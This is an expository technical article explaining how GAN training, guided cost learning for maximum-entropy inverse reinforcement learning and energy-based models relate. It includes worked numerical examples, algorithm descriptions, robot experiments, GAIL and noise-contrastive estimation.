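# The equivalence between generative adversarial networks, guided cost learning and energy-based models

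## Energy-based models, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two models against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator classifies samples as real or generated. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers, from recorded behaviour, the cost or reward that explains it. Chelsea Finn, Paul Christiano, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that GAN training can carry out guided cost learning, a sampling-based algorithm for maximum-entropy IRL that Finn, Levine and Abbeel had presented earlier that year. This holds if the discriminator contains a learned cost and the generator's own probability density. Maximum-entropy IRL is a special case of an energy-based model, so the same scheme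 can train energy-based models of images or other data.

### Energy-based models and the partition function

An energy-based model gives every possible object x a single number, its energy E_θ(x), and converts energies into probabilities:

p_θ(x) = exp(−E_θ(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E_θ(x)) dx

Here θ stands for the adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. Low energy means high probability. The constant Z, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. For discrete objects, the integral becomes a sum.

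Almost any function can serve as the energy, as long as Z is finite. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, observe that many distributions are simpler to write this way than in a form that is easy to sample from, but that inference then takes much more computation. Most of the difficulty is in computing Z. For a 28 by 28 image whose pixels are each either black or white, Z is a sum of 2^784 terms, or about 10^236. Some energies have a structure that shortens the sum, but a general neural network does not. Z also changes whenever θ changes, so computing it once is not enough.

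The ratio of two probabilities, p_θ(x)/p_θ(x′), can be computed without Z, because Z cancels and leaves exp(E_θ(x′) − E_θ(x)). Markov chain Monte Carlo methods use this to sample from p_θ. They repeatedly propose a change to x and accept or reject it using the difference in energy, and after enough steps they produce approximate samples. Finn and colleagues note that when the distribution has several separate peaks, a chain can take arbitrarily long to produce a diverse set of samples.

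Fitting the model to data requires accounting for Z. A training rule that only lowered the energy of the data could succeed by lowering the energy of every input, and the model would learn nothing. Maximizing the likelihood prevents this because the log-likelihood subtracts log Z, which rises when energies fall everywhere.

### Inverse reinforcement learning with maximum entropy

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states by taking actions. A policy π(a | s) specifies the probability of each action a in state s, and the environment's dynamics determine the next state. A trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Its probability q(τ) is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action under the policy, and each transition under the dynamics.

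Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a cost c that would explain an expert's demonstrations, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that keeps a given cost low. (A reward is a cost with its sign reversed.) Many costs can explain the same demonstrations. For example, a cost of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) distinguish ambiguities that never affect the optimal policy, such as the overall scale of the reward, from those that do, though perhaps only in states the demonstrations never reach. Human demonstrators also make mistakes, and a model that assumes perfect behaviour would assign zero probability to demonstrations that contain them.

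Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, eased both difficulties with a probabilistic model, which they used for people's route preferences. The method describes each trajectory by a set of features; for a driver these might be distance on motorways and number of turns. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the demonstrations' average features. The maximum-entropy principle selects the most spread-out of them, the one that adds least beyond what the demonstrations establish. Solving that constrained problem gives an exponential form, with a cost that is a weighted sum of the features. Later methods kept the form and replaced the weighted sum with a neural network:

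p_θ(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z, where c_θ(τ) = Σ_t c_θ(s_t, a_t)

This is an energy-based model whose objects are trajectories and whose energy is the cost. Z is now computed over all trajectories that the dynamics allow. The formula assumes deterministic dynamics; random transitions introduce further factors. A trajectory whose cost is one unit higher is about 2.7 times less probable, so the model gives an expert's mistakes a low but nonzero probability. The cost is still not uniquely determined, because adding the same constant to the cost of every trajectory rescales Z and leaves p_θ unchanged.

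To fit the cost, maximum likelihood minimises the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations. Write p for their distribution and 𝔼_p for an average over it:

L(θ) = 𝔼_p[−log p_θ(τ)] = 𝔼_p[c_θ(τ)] + log Z

The gradient of the first term is the average cost gradient over the demonstrations. The second term takes one more step:

∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∇ ∫ exp(−c_θ(τ)) dτ = −∫ p_θ(τ) ∇c_θ(τ) dτ = −𝔼_{p_θ}[∇c_θ(τ)]

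The exact gradient is therefore

∇L(θ) = 𝔼_p[∇c_θ(τ)] − 𝔼_{p_θ}[∇c_θ(τ)]

that is, the average cost gradient over the demonstrations minus the average over the model's own samples. Gradient descent lowers the cost of what the expert did and raises the cost of what the model currently expects.

Suppose there are three possible trajectories, with costs 0, 1 and 2. Then Z = 1 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 1.503, and the model's probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose also that the expert takes each of the first two trajectories half the time and never takes the third. If each trajectory's cost is a free parameter, the gradient of the loss with respect to that cost is the demonstration frequency minus the model's probability, which gives −0.165, +0.255 and −0.090. A gradient descent step therefore raises the first cost, lowers the second and raises the third. The first cost rises even though the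 expert often chose that trajectory, because the model had made it too probable. At a solution with finite costs, the model's probabilities would equal the demonstration frequencies. Here no finite cost gives the third trajectory zero probability, so its cost keeps growing as its probability approaches zero.

The difficulty is the second average, which requires samples from p_θ. Gleave and Toyer point out that computing Z amounts to solving a reinforcement learning problem optimally, with a bonus for randomness (entropy) in the policy. In a small, discrete environment with known dynamics, dynamic programming does this exactly. Set V_T(s) = 0 at the final step T and work backwards:

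V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp(−c_θ(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′))

where s′ is the state that follows s after action a. Then Z = exp(V₀(s₀)). With 4 actions and 50 steps there are about 10^30 action sequences, but with 100 states the recursion needs only 100 × 4 × 50 = 20,000 terms. It still has to be repeated after each update of the cost, and the exact calculation is out of reach when the dynamics are unknown or the state space is large and continuous. Guided cost learning instead estimates Z by importance sampling, which reweights samples from another distribution.

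### The GAN game

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). The generator turns random noise into a sample x, and the density of the samples it produces is q. The discriminator takes a sample and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from the data, whose density is p. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for a two-class classifier, on equal numbers of real and generated samples:

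L_D = 𝔼_p[−log D(x)] + 𝔼_q[−log(1 − D(x))]

Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, describes two common losses for the generator. The minimax loss, 𝔼_q[log(1 − D(x))], reverses the sign of the discriminator's loss. The non-saturating loss is 𝔼_q[−log D(x)]. Both fall as D(x) rises on generated samples, but their slopes differ when the discriminator easily identifies those samples. Let ℓ be the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D). The minimax loss has slope −D with respect to ℓ, while the non-saturating loss has slope −(1 − D). If D = 0.01 on a generated sample, the slopes are −0.01 and −0.99, so the minimax loss gives the generator almost no signal when it most needs to improve. Finn and colleagues use the sum of the two losses, which is the average of −ℓ and has slope −1 everywhere.

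For a fixed generator the best discriminator has a closed form. At a single point x, the loss contributes −p(x) log D − q(x) log(1 − D). Setting its derivative with respect to D to zero gives

−p(x)/D + q(x)/(1 − D) = 0, and hence D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. If the data density at some point is 0.3 and the generator's is 0.1, the best output is 0.75. The log-odds at the optimum are log p(x) − log q(x), so an optimal discriminator encodes the ratio of the two densities. Anyone who also knows q can recover p from that ratio, and the special discriminator of 2016 relies on this.

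*Generative Adversarial Networks* also proves that, against an optimal discriminator, the minimax generator does best only when q = p. The discriminator then outputs one half everywhere. These results assume an idealised game in which D can take any value at each point independently. Real training adjusts the weights of neural networks, and Goodfellow notes that the convergence proof no longer applies because it relies on convexity. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that, with finite models and samples, training can cycle or collapse onto a few kinds of output. A trained discriminator may therefore be some way from the optimum, p/(p + q).

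### The two directions of the KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = 𝔼_p[log(p(x)/q(x))]

It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. Maximum-entropy IRL with a learned sampler uses both directions. Fitting the cost by maximum likelihood minimises KL(p ‖ p_θ), which differs from L(θ) only by a constant that depends on the demonstrations. Training a policy to sample from the current model minimises the reverse:

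KL(q ‖ p_θ) = 𝔼_q[c_θ(τ)] + 𝔼_q[log q(τ)] + log Z

Minimising the first term lowers the expected cost, and minimising the second spreads q out, since 𝔼_q[log q] is the negative of its entropy. The third term does not depend on q, so the policy can be trained without computing Z.

When a model is too simple to match its target, the direction decides which error it makes. Goodfellow illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Minimising KL(data ‖ model) produces a broad curve that covers both peaks and the gap between them; minimising KL(model ‖ data) produces a curve on one peak. A version with three outcomes shows why. Let the data fall left, middle and right with probabilities 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495, and compare two crude models:

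| Model | Left, middle, right | KL(data ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One peak | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Averaging over the data penalises the one-peak model for giving very little probability to half of the data, a tendency usually called mode-covering. If the average is taken over the model instead, the spread-out model is penalised for placing a third of its samples where data rarely occur, which is called mode-seeking.

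Many GANs produce sharp but repetitive samples. Goodfellow attributes the repetition to a defect in the training procedure, though he once thought a mode-seeking objective explained both features. With an optimal discriminator, the minimax game minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the data and model distributions from their equal mixture and behaves somewhat more like the mode-seeking KL(model ‖ data). Goodfellow gives two reasons against this earlier explanation. GANs that minimise an approximation of KL(data ‖ model) still produce sharp samples from few modes, and KL(model ‖ data) favours as many modes as the model has capacity for, whereas GANs often settle on fewer.

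### How the parts correspond

Maximum-entropy IRL is by definition an energy-based model, with trajectories τ in place of x and cost in place of energy. The correspondence with GANs needs an argument, because an ordinary discriminator has no separate cost or normalising constant. It learns a density ratio, which depends on both the data and the generator.

| Part | Energy-based model | Maximum-entropy IRL | Ordinary GAN |
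|---|---|---|---|
| Examples to match (density p) | Data | Demonstrations | Real data |
| Learned judge of samples | Energy E_θ(x) | Cost c_θ(τ) | Discriminator D(x) |
| Source of new samples (density q) | Sampler | Policy | Generator |
| Normalising constant | Z | Z | None |
| Objective for the judge | Maximum likelihood | Maximum likelihood | Cross-entropy |
| Objective for a learned source | Low energy, high entropy | Low cost, high entropy | High D(x) on its samples |

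## Guided cost learning and its sampled partition function

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) presents a method for learning neural-network costs for robots with unknown dynamics, where dynamic programming cannot compute the partition function Z. Guided cost learning (GCL) estimates Z from trajectories that the robot runs, and uses the current cost to train the policy that generates them. Many earlier IRL methods solved the whole control problem again for each candidate cost, whereas GCL updates the cost inside the loop that improves the policy.

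### Estimating Z from samples

Multiplying and dividing by a density q turns Z into an average over samples from q:

Z = ∫ exp(−c_θ(τ)) dτ = ∫ q(τ) · [exp(−c_θ(τ)) / q(τ)] dτ = 𝔼_q[exp(−c_θ(τ)) / q(τ)]

This holds for any q that gives every possible trajectory a positive density. Dividing by q corrects for how often each trajectory turns up in the sample. With N demonstrations τ_i and M samples τ_j from q, the maximum-likelihood loss becomes

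L(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i c_θ(τ_i) + log[(1/M) Σ_j w_j], where w_j = exp(−c_θ(τ_j)) / q(τ_j)

The derivative of w_j is −w_j ∇c_θ(τ_j), so the gradient is

∇L(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i ∇c_θ(τ_i) − Σ_j (w_j / Σ_k w_k) ∇c_θ(τ_j)

The second sum estimates the average cost gradient under p_θ, although none of the samples came from p_θ. Each sample's gradient is multiplied by its share of the total weight. Llorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, note that such self-normalised averages are biased for a finite sample but converge to the right value as the sample grows.

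The weights do not require a model of the dynamics. If transitions are random, their probabilities appear in both the model and q and cancel in the ratio. q then contributes only the policy's action probabilities, which can be computed because the algorithm sets the policy. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) had already used this cancellation to learn rewards without a dynamics model.

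### Why a fixed sampling distribution fails

The three earlier trajectories, with costs 0, 1 and 2, have Z = 1.503. If q picks each with probability 1/3, the weights are 3, 1.10 and 0.41, and an estimate of Z from 20 samples has a typical relative error of about 16%. If q instead picks the zero-cost trajectory only 1% of the time and splits the rest equally, the weights become 100, 0.74 and 0.27. About 82% of batches of 20 then miss the zero-cost trajectory and give an estimate near 0.51, a third of the true value. A batch that includes it once gives about 5.5. The estimator is still correct on average, but hardly any single batch gives an estimate close to Z.

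The relative variance of a single weight equals the chi-squared divergence between p_θ and q, as Llorente and Martino show. This divergence is large when q rarely samples trajectories that are likely under p_θ. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting the number of samples needed is about exp(KL(p_θ ‖ q)), so a divergence of 10 requires roughly 22,000 samples and a divergence of 20 requires nearly 500 million. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, studied the worst case when only the KL divergence is known. In that case, the number of samples needed to estimate Z to within a fraction ε grows exponentially in the divergence divided by ε. On a robot, each sample is a physical run. A q chosen in advance also has to match a distribution that changes with every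 update of the cost.

Earlier sample-based methods mostly kept q fixed. Relative entropy IRL, by Boularias and colleagues, stays as close as possible to a baseline policy while matching the demonstrations' features, and weights trajectories drawn from a fixed sampling policy. It learned a reward for the ball-in-a-cup game from 10 successful human demonstrations. The reward was a weighted sum of 290 hand-designed features, some of which marked whether the ball was in the cup. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the method learned a reward that let policies trained in simulation catch the ball every time.

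Path integral IRL (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, 2013) also used a weighted sum of features and drew its samples near the demonstrations. A related method by Aghasadeghi and Bretl (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, 2011) came closer to adaptive sampling. It began with 50 trajectories around a single demonstration and, in each round, added the best trajectory under the current cost. Both path integral methods left out the importance weights, so their sums do not converge to Z as samples accumulate.

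Choosing the samples remains difficult. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) sums over a demonstration and other observed trajectories, and calls finding a representative set a key challenge. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on GCL and keeps its importance sampling.

### Moving q towards exp(−c)

The best q for estimating Z is p_θ itself, which is proportional to exp(−c_θ). Every weight then equals exp(−c_θ(τ)) / p_θ(τ) = Z, so a single sample gives Z exactly. In the example, 1/0.665, 0.368/0.245 and 0.135/0.090 all come to about 1.50. This q can't be used at the start, because evaluating p_θ requires the unknown Z. For estimating the gradient, q = p_θ is good but not quite the best choice. It makes the estimate an ordinary average over the model's own samples, but Llorente and Martino show that a self-normalised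 average has the least variance when q also favours samples on which the averaged quantity is far from its mean.

After each change to the cost, GCL uses reinforcement learning to update the policy and reduce KL(q ‖ p_θ) by lowering the expected cost while keeping the entropy of q high. Without the entropy term, q would collapse onto the lowest-cost trajectory, and its samples would give no information about the other terms in the partition function.

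Gleave and Toyer point out that a few reinforcement learning steps on the policy can suffice after each cost update, because the importance weights correct for the remaining difference between q and p_θ. The loop in Finn's slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes one policy step per cost update.

However, the policy update and the estimator are sensitive to different errors in q. Reinforcement learning reduces KL(q ‖ p_θ), which is mode-seeking, whereas the accuracy of the estimate depends on divergences that average over p_θ. The two agree when q can match p_θ exactly, but GCL's policies are Gaussian. If there are two good routes around an obstacle, a Gaussian policy may cover only one. The estimate of Z then leaves out most of the other route's contribution, and the policy update does little to correct this. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that the variance can be very high when q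 misses low-cost trajectories, which is one reason they mix demonstrations into the samples.

### The two algorithms

The outer algorithm alternates between the robot, the cost and the policy:

1. Start with a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy q_k and record a few trajectories.
3. Add them to a pool of all the trajectories collected so far.
4. Update the cost on this pool, using the inner algorithm.
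5. Improve the policy on the updated cost, using only the newest trajectories, and return to step 2.

The algorithm returns both the final cost and the final policy. For step 5, Finn, Levine and Abbeel adapted a method that Levine and Abbeel published in 2014. The method fits a linear model of the dynamics at each time step to the newest trajectories, then improves the controller with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard solution for linear systems with quadratic costs. A limit on the KL divergence between the new and old policies keeps the robot where the linear model is roughly valid, and prevents the policy from changing too much in response to a poor early cost.

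The inner algorithm fits the cost by stochastic gradient descent:

1. Draw a small batch of demonstrations and a small batch from the pool.
2. Add the demonstrations to the pool batch.
3. Compute the weighted gradient, treating the demonstrations as the expert's data in the first sum and the combined batch as samples in the second.
4. Take a gradient step on the cost parameters, and repeat.

Stochastic gradient methods suit losses that are sums over examples. Here the loss includes the logarithm of a sum over all samples, so the gradient from a small batch is a biased estimate of the full gradient. Finn, Levine and Abbeel found that the procedure still worked.

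### Old samples and demonstrations in the batch

The pool contains trajectories from several policies, so no single q describes it. GCL divides by the average of their densities, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel call a fusion distribution. With k policies q_1, …, q_k, the loss is

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i c_θ(τ_i) + log[(1/M) Σ_j z_j exp(−c_θ(τ_j))], where z_j = 1 / [(1/k) Σ_κ q_κ(τ_j)]

This lets the robot reuse every run. It also limits the weights, because the average density is at least 1/k of the largest of the k densities, so z_j is at most k times what it would be under the policy most likely to produce τ_j. A policy that rarely produces τ_j therefore cannot make its weight enormous if another policy produces it often.

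Adding the demonstrations to the samples prevents a more serious failure. If a batch has no sample near a demonstration, a neural network can lower that demonstration's cost without limit and leave the estimate of Z unchanged, so the loss also falls without limit. Finn, Levine and Abbeel report that this happened frequently with small batches.

Once the demonstrations are in the batch, the sampled loss has a floor. Every term in the sum is positive, so the logarithm is at least log(z_i/M) − c_θ(τ_i) for each demonstration τ_i. Averaging this inequality over the N demonstrations in the batch cancels their costs:

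L(θ) ≥ (1/N) Σ_i log(z_i / M)

The right-hand side does not depend on the cost if the densities used to compute z_i are held fixed. Lowering a demonstration's cost now also raises the estimate of Z.

Calculating the weights requires the density from which the expert drew the demonstrations, which is unknown. GCL approximates it with a single Gaussian, fitted using the mean and variance of the demonstrated trajectories. The later paper on GANs replaces this Gaussian with the current model p_θ.

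Two regularisers also constrain the cost. One penalises abrupt changes in its slope over time, on both demonstrations and samples. The other is meant to make the cost fall steadily along each demonstration, which suits tasks that end at a goal. Without the first, the learned trajectories failed to insert the peg in the simulated task described below. Gleave and Toyer regard the regularisers and mixing in demonstrations as tricks that GCL needs in practice, so its results do not come from the sampled likelihood alone.

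### Tests in simulation

Finn, Levine and Abbeel first checked whether GCL could recover a known distribution. They drew 40 demonstrations from four linear-Gaussian trajectory distributions. In each distribution, a point mass travelled to the origin from a different starting point. The KL divergence between GCL's trajectories and the true ones, summed over 100 time steps, was 230.66 when the weights used the demonstrations' true densities and 272.71 when they used the Gaussian estimate, so the approximation lost little accuracy here.

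Removing either the importance weights or the entropy term gave a similar mean, but without the weights the variance was far too high, and without the entropy term it was zero. Both were needed to recover the distribution, though the match was still only approximate, with a divergence of more than 2 per time step. The test also favored the Gaussian assumption, because the true distributions were Gaussian.

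The main comparison used three simulated tasks: steering around obstacles in two dimensions, reaching past obstacles with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 0.1 metres deep with a seven-joint arm. The demonstrations came from a policy trained on a known cost. Finn, Levine and Abbeel compared GCL with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, which they extended to neural-network costs. Each of these methods drew its background samples from a random controller or from one fitted to the demonstrations, while GCL collected five new trajectories per policy update. Results were averaged over four runs from each of four starting conditions.

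GCL generally learned harder tasks than the other two methods. Giving those methods more samples generally did not help, because the extra samples came from the same distribution. This is direct evidence that adapting q helps, since all three methods could use the same kind of cost.

### Tests on a robot

The next tests used a PR2, a robot with seven-joint arms. People demonstrated each task by moving the robot's arm through it. The main text gives 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, though the appendix lists only 20 for the first. In that task the robot had to place a plate gently in the correct slot of a dish rack. A cost function the researchers wrote by hand had produced an aggressive motion that cracked a plate.

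In the second task the robot poured almonds from one cup into another. It could locate the target cup only through visual features, which a separate network had learned from camera images. The success rate is the percentage of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

| Task and cost | Relative entropy IRL | GCL's own policy | New policy trained on GCL's finished cost |
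|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

GCL learned the dish task with 90 samples and the two cup positions with 75 and 130. Relative entropy IRL had 100 samples for the dish task and 150 for each cup position. The affine cost used the raw inputs instead of the network's learned features, and its failure indicates that pouring needed a more flexible cost.

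The 84.7% is for a policy that trained at the test position while GCL was still adjusting the cost. Relative entropy IRL learns a cost first and trains a policy on it afterwards, so GCL's 34% is the closer comparison with its 10%. GCL still does better, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 84.7% and 10%. The evidence is also limited to one robot, two tasks and three test positions.

### What the 34% shows about the learned cost

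The cost gradient uses only demonstrations and trajectories from GCL's own policies. Elsewhere, the network extrapolates the cost. GCL's policy started near the demonstrations and moved in small steps, and when it entered a new region, its samples helped to correct the cost there. When a new policy is trained on the finished cost, the cost is no longer corrected, so the policy can reach regions where a low cost is not meaningful or where the cost does not guide it towards the goal.

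Finn, Levine and Abbeel concluded that their costs for complex robot skills explained the demonstrations only locally. For such tasks they suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost. That is reasonable for imitation, but it gives up the main product of IRL, a cost that can train other policies. The problem is not universal, since new policies trained on the cost learned for the dish task succeeded every time.

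The pouring test also used new cup positions, so it does not show whether the fault came from those positions or from training a new policy on the learned cost. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that training a new policy was enough to expose the fault, even when the task stayed the same. They trained several IRL methods on a small navigation task with four demonstrations, each five steps long. GCL's own policy finished at the goal, with an average squared distance of 0.00. A new policy trained on the same cost finished at 2.07 from the same starting positions and at 1.60 from new ones.

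Szot and colleagues also ran maximum-entropy IRL with Z computed exactly on a grid. New policies trained on the resulting cost finished at 0.30 from the original starts and 0.36 from the new ones, although results varied widely between runs. The exact method uses the same likelihood as GCL, so most of GCL's error in this task probably came from its sampling and training rather than from the maximum-entropy objective.

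## A discriminator that contains the generator's density

Guided cost learning fits its cost function by maximising a likelihood estimated from samples. Finn and colleagues showed that a classifier can also learn such a cost function, provided the classifier's formula includes the generator's density q.

### From the optimal discriminator to a learned cost

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)). An ordinary GAN trains a network to produce this whole value, because its generator supplies samples without their density. A policy's action probabilities, however, determine q(τ), up to transition probabilities that cancel. That leaves only p to learn. Finn and colleagues therefore put the known q into the formula and give the numerator the maximum-entropy form:

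D_θ(τ) = p_θ(τ) / (p_θ(τ) + q(τ)), where p_θ(τ) = exp(−c_θ(τ)) / Z

Dividing D by 1 − D removes the shared denominator and leaves p_θ/q. The log-odds are therefore

log D_θ(τ) − log(1 − D_θ(τ)) = −c_θ(τ) − log Z − log q(τ)

The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + exp(−ℓ)), turns log-odds back into a probability:

D_θ(τ) = σ(−c_θ(τ) − log Z − log q(τ))

This discriminator is close to a standard two-class network, which applies a sigmoid to a learned function plus a trainable constant, the bias. Here the learned function is −c_θ and the bias is −log Z. The only difference is that the discriminator also subtracts log q(τ), which has no parameters for it to train. Training doesn't require computing the integral for Z, because gradient descent adjusts Z together with the weights of the cost. Until training settles, p_θ may not integrate to one.

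A change in Z can offset any constant added to every cost, so *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) omits Z and writes the numerator as exp(f), where f stands for −c − log Z.

The three trajectories with costs 0, 1 and 2 illustrate the formula. Suppose the expert chooses each trajectory exactly as often as the costs imply, so the costs are already correct. An early generator picks the trajectory with cost 2 half the time, and a converged generator matches the expert's frequencies.

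| | Trajectory 1 | Trajectory 2 | Trajectory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost c | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expert's frequency p | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Early generator q | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds | 1.20 | −0.20 | −1.71 |
| D | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Converged generator q | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the third trajectory and the early generator, the log-odds are −2 − 0.41 + 0.69, or about −1.71, so the discriminator gives a 15% probability that the trajectory came from the expert. Computing p/(p + q) directly gives the same answer, 0.090/0.590 = 0.15.

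### What the cost keeps when the generator changes

As the generator in the table improves, a free discriminator's log-odds must change from 1.20, −0.20 and −1.71 to zero. In the density-aware discriminator, the costs stay at 0, 1 and 2, and only the log q term changes. Finn and colleagues note that the optimal numerator is p regardless of the generator, and suggest that this may make training much more stable, but they ran no experiments to test it.

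This independence requires a cost network flexible enough to represent −log p. A less flexible network has to make errors somewhere, and the generator influences where. Near the optimum, a small error δ in the log of the numerator adds about

½ δ² · p(τ)q(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ))

to the loss at that trajectory. For the first trajectory, the factor pq/(p + q) is 0.33 when the generator has converged, but only about 0.01 when the generator picks that trajectory 1% of the time. The same error then costs about 34 times less. If the generator never produces a trajectory, the factor is zero, and the loss does not constrain the cost there at all. The density-aware discriminator therefore shares a weakness of guided cost learning: away from the trajectories it trains on, its cost is an extrapolation.

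When the generator has converged and D = 1/2 everywhere, the log-odds are zero and q equals p. Rearranging gives

c_θ(τ) = −log p(τ) − log Z

In the example, −log p is 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, which are the three costs plus log Z. These values preserve the differences between the costs, even though the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two sources.

When the generator's density q equals the expert's density p, −log q equals −log p, so the generator's density contains the same information as the cost. A separate cost is more useful when the generator cannot match the expert, for example when there are two good routes and the policy is Gaussian. A designer can also restrict a separate cost, for instance to depend only on states, which is not possible with a policy's action probabilities.

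### GAIL and the free discriminator

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a free discriminator and kept only the policy. Their method, GAIL, classifies single state–action pairs. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step that makes the discriminator better at telling the policy's state–action pairs from the expert's.
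3. Improve the policy with log D as its cost, using trust region policy optimisation, a method that limits how far the policy can move in one step.

Ho and Ermon label the classes the opposite way from most GAN papers. Their D is high for the policy's state-action pairs, so a low log D indicates expert-like behaviour.

Their derivation started from a causal form of maximum-entropy IRL with a penalty on the cost function, not from GANs. They asked which policy results from learning a cost and then training on it, and proved that this policy trades off high entropy against a close match to the expert's occupancy measure, which records how often an agent visits each state–action pair, with later visits counting for less. The penalty determines how the mismatch is measured. One choice of penalty gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which a GAN discriminator estimates by classification. The policy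 can then train directly against the discriminator, with no separate IRL stage.

On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a humanoid walking task, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning, which learns the expert's actions by supervised learning, never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, Reacher. GAIL also needed about as many trial runs as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

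The discriminator is much less useful once training is over. If the policy matches the expert, D is one half and the cost is log ½ ≈ −0.69 for every state-action pair. A new policy can't learn anything from a constant cost, which is why Fu and colleagues call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

With an entropy bonus, D has to vary a little at equilibrium to keep the policy near the expert, because under a constant cost the policy would be rewarded only for randomness. Ho and Ermon included the bonus in their theory but set its weight to zero on every task except Reacher, where they used 0.001.

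Finn and colleagues interpret GAIL as training its policy on a cost learned through maximum-entropy IRL, and say this cost is implicit in the discriminator and cannot be recovered. Their proof does not establish that GAIL learns a cost this way, because it requires a discriminator that contains the generator's density, which GAIL's does not. Ho and Ermon's theorem supports a weaker version of the claim, in which the IRL problem includes a particular penalty on the cost and an entropy term that their experiments mostly omit.

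The second part is correct for GAIL. With the usual labels, recovering log p from a free discriminator's log-odds requires adding log q back. In GAIL, q would have to be the density of the policy's state–action pairs, which is the probability of the action multiplied by how often the policy visits the state. The algorithm can compute the action probability but has no formula for the visit frequency. This problem doesn't arise with whole trajectories, because a user who kept log q(τ) could add it to the log-odds of a well-trained free discriminator and obtain the cost up to a constant.

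### Noise-contrastive estimation had the same classifier

The density-aware discriminator has a precedent in statistics. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, proposed fitting an unnormalised model by training it to tell data from artificial noise of known density. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, give the theory in full. Their classifier outputs

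p_θ(x) / (p_θ(x) + ν q(x))

where q is the noise density and ν is the number of noise samples per data sample. With ν = 1 and p_θ = exp(−c_θ)/Z, this is the density-aware discriminator. They also treat log(1/Z) as a parameter to learn, so the trainable bias dates from 2010 as well.

Maximum likelihood cannot treat Z this way. Each time Z is halved, p_θ doubles at every data point and the average log-likelihood rises by 0.69, without limit. In the classifier, increasing p_θ also raises D on noise samples, which the loss penalises. If Z is half its correct value in the converged example, D becomes 2/3 everywhere and the loss rises from 1.386 to 1.504. Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that the only optimum is the data density itself, given unlimited data, a fully flexible model and noise with positive density wherever the data have it. This optimum integrates to one even though training does not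 impose that constraint.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommend noise that has a density formula, is easy to sample and resembles the data, and they suggest using as many noise samples as the computer can handle. If the noise is very different from the data, the classification is too easy and the model may learn little about the data's structure. This agrees with the factor pq/(p + q), which is small where data are common but noise samples are rare.

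Their results also show that when the noise distribution equals the data distribution, the variance of the estimated parameters is 1 + 1/ν times its value with unlimited noise, where ν is the number of noise samples per data sample. A converged generator that supplies one sample per demonstration therefore doubles the variance, while ten samples per demonstration would raise it by only 10%.

Another drawback of fixed noise is that learning slows dramatically once the model is roughly right about even a small subset of the variables, as Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues observed in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), the paper that introduced GANs. A trained generator helps because it moves towards the data and keeps the classification difficult. The optimal numerator is p for any noise that covers the data, so changing the noise between updates does not change what a flexible model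 should learn.

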